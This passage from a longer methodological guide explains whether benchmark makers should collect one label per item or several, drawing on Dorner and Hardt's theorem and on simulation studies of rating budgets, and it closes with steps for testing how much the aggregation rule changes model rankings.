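Benchmark makers with a fixed budget have to choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels for each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is usually better for deciding which of two classifiers is more accurate.

In their model, there are two possible labels, and the better classifier has accuracy p + ε and the worse one has accuracy p. A total of k labels is divided evenly among n = k/m items, so each item gets m labels, where m is odd. Each annotator is right with probability q > 1/2, and the majority label becomes the reference label. With one label per item, the better classifier's expected lead is (2q − 1)ε. With several, the majority's accuracy replaces q in this formula.

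Suppose the classifiers are right 82% and 80% of the time, annotators are right 80% of the time, all errors are independent and the budget is 1,500 labels. A normal approximation gives:

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the reference labels | Expected lead, in points | Chance that the better model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80% | 1.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 500 | 90% | 1.6 | 74% |
| 5 | 300 | 94% | 1.8 | 71% |

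Collecting three labels per item makes the reference labels more accurate, which widens the expected lead by about a third here and by at most half for any q. But it also leaves a third as many items, which makes the measured lead √3 (about 1.73) times as noisy, so the noise always grows by a larger factor than the expected lead.

The full theorem allows the classifiers' errors to be related to each other and to the label errors. It relies on two assumptions:

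- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right.
- Differences in difficulty between items don't reduce the benefit of majority voting disproportionately where the better classifier is wrong.

The earlier example with easy and difficult items breaks the first assumption. Dorner and Hardt suggest that it could also fail if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. In such cases, combining several labels can correct the wrong order that single labels would produce.

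The theorem covers only sufficiently large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no meaningful exception when the assumptions held. Single labels also did better in two-thirds of the combinations that broke the first assumption. The combinations form an evenly spaced grid, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how often single labels would win on real benchmarks.

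The advantage is greater when there are more models to compare. Suppose the best classifier is right 85% of the time, the others are right at most 75% of the time, and annotators are right 75% of the time. With 1,500 single labels, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee a 95% chance that the best classifier ranks first among 17 models. If the same 1,500 labels are split three per item across 500 items, their formula gives that guarantee for only about three models.

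Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most of the annotator population would choose. Their assumption that annotators are right more than half the time is then true by definition, except in exact ties. For the same reason, a benchmark maker can't use the theorem to decide whether the majority's view is the right target. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks with three or more labels, or the accuracy of each model's score. In the example above, the better model would score about 69% against single labels, although its true accuracy is 82%.

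New items also have to be cheap. If annotators are right 80% of the time, collecting three labels per item is better once finding an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. X-rays of a rare disease could easily cost that much.

The theorem is about collecting new labels, so it doesn't justify discarding votes a benchmark already has. Researchers also can't test a different aggregation rule on a benchmark with only one label per item. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find ambiguities in the task and improve the instructions, and then collecting one label per item for the main test set. Keeping the labels from that sample would at least allow a rough test of other rules.

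*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result from real ratings. Studies with one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

### When more ratings per item help

Extra ratings per item help more when the metric compares a model with the full split of votes. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, the share among five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so a model that predicts 60% is hard to tell apart from one that predicts 70% on that comment. With 100 annotators, the standard error is five points.

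In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off with simulations fitted to seven datasets, including Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets. They compared an ideal model, whose answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, with a slightly altered copy. When they measured the distance between each model's average answer and the average human rating, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the comparison more reliable.

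When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. This is because a small change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer.

Those simulations used numerical ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. The figures come from a summary of the study in *Thesis Proposal* (Pandita and Homan, 2026).

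| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Vote-share distance: total ratings | Vote-share distance: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs Q1 (tweets about work) | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs Q3 (tweets about work) | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

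For accuracy against the most popular label, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The fifth dataset has 12 possible labels, while the theorem covers only the two-label case. For the distance between vote shares, the best number of ratings per item was always at least 40. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that reliable results often need more than 10 raters per item, but this doesn't apply to accuracy on most of these datasets.

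The small budgets in the last two columns are not realistic targets. Dividing each total by the ratings per item gives only one to eight items. That is enough in the simulation because the researchers made the second model worse in the same general way on every item. Real models do well on some items and badly on others, and a test with eight items would miss most of those differences.

The artificial models also gave as many answers per item as there were human ratings, so adding ratings reduced the noise in the models' answers as well as in the reference labels. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers, by contrast, give one fixed answer per item. This difference may be one reason why the later study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues found that 40 ratings per item, rather than one, was best for accuracy on DICES.

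The number of ratings needed also depends on how close the models are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues drew raters separately for each item in DICES and needed 5,000 ratings to detect the model with 30% of its answers changed, and 25,000 when 20% had changed. *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, by Basile, Sarvazyan and González, provides software for estimating the smallest difference a planned test could detect.

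### Testing a change of rule

If a benchmark's makers have released per-annotator labels and the models' outputs, anyone can test how much the aggregation rule matters:

1. **Fix everything except the rule.** Keep the same outputs, items and metric, as in the earlier comparison of hard and soft labels.
2. **Choose the rules in advance.** Write down each rule with its tie-breaking method, quota or group weights before looking at any rankings. Someone who tries enough variants will probably find one that reverses a close pair.
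3. **Score the models under each rule.** Keep items on which a rule produces a tie, because dropping them would change the test set as well as the labels.
4. **Report the size of the change.** Give Kendall's tau, the number of models displaced, whether first place changed, and the score gap under both rules for every pair that swapped.
5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Run the paired bootstrap on items, then repeat it with annotators redrawn too, fitting models such as Dawid–Skene again each time. Give an interval for the change in each important gap, and compare the number of reversals with how often each rule reverses its own order.
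6. **Repeat the test on items with high disagreement.** Define these by the votes, for example as all three-to-two splits, and not by which models got them right. Effects should be larger here but less certain. If 28% of items qualify, the standard error of a model's accuracy will be almost twice as large as on the full set, even if the scores are equally variable.

Majority vote, vote shares and every quota rule give unanimous items the same labels, so switching between these rules should not change the ranking on those items. If it does, there is a mistake in the code or something other than the rule has changed.
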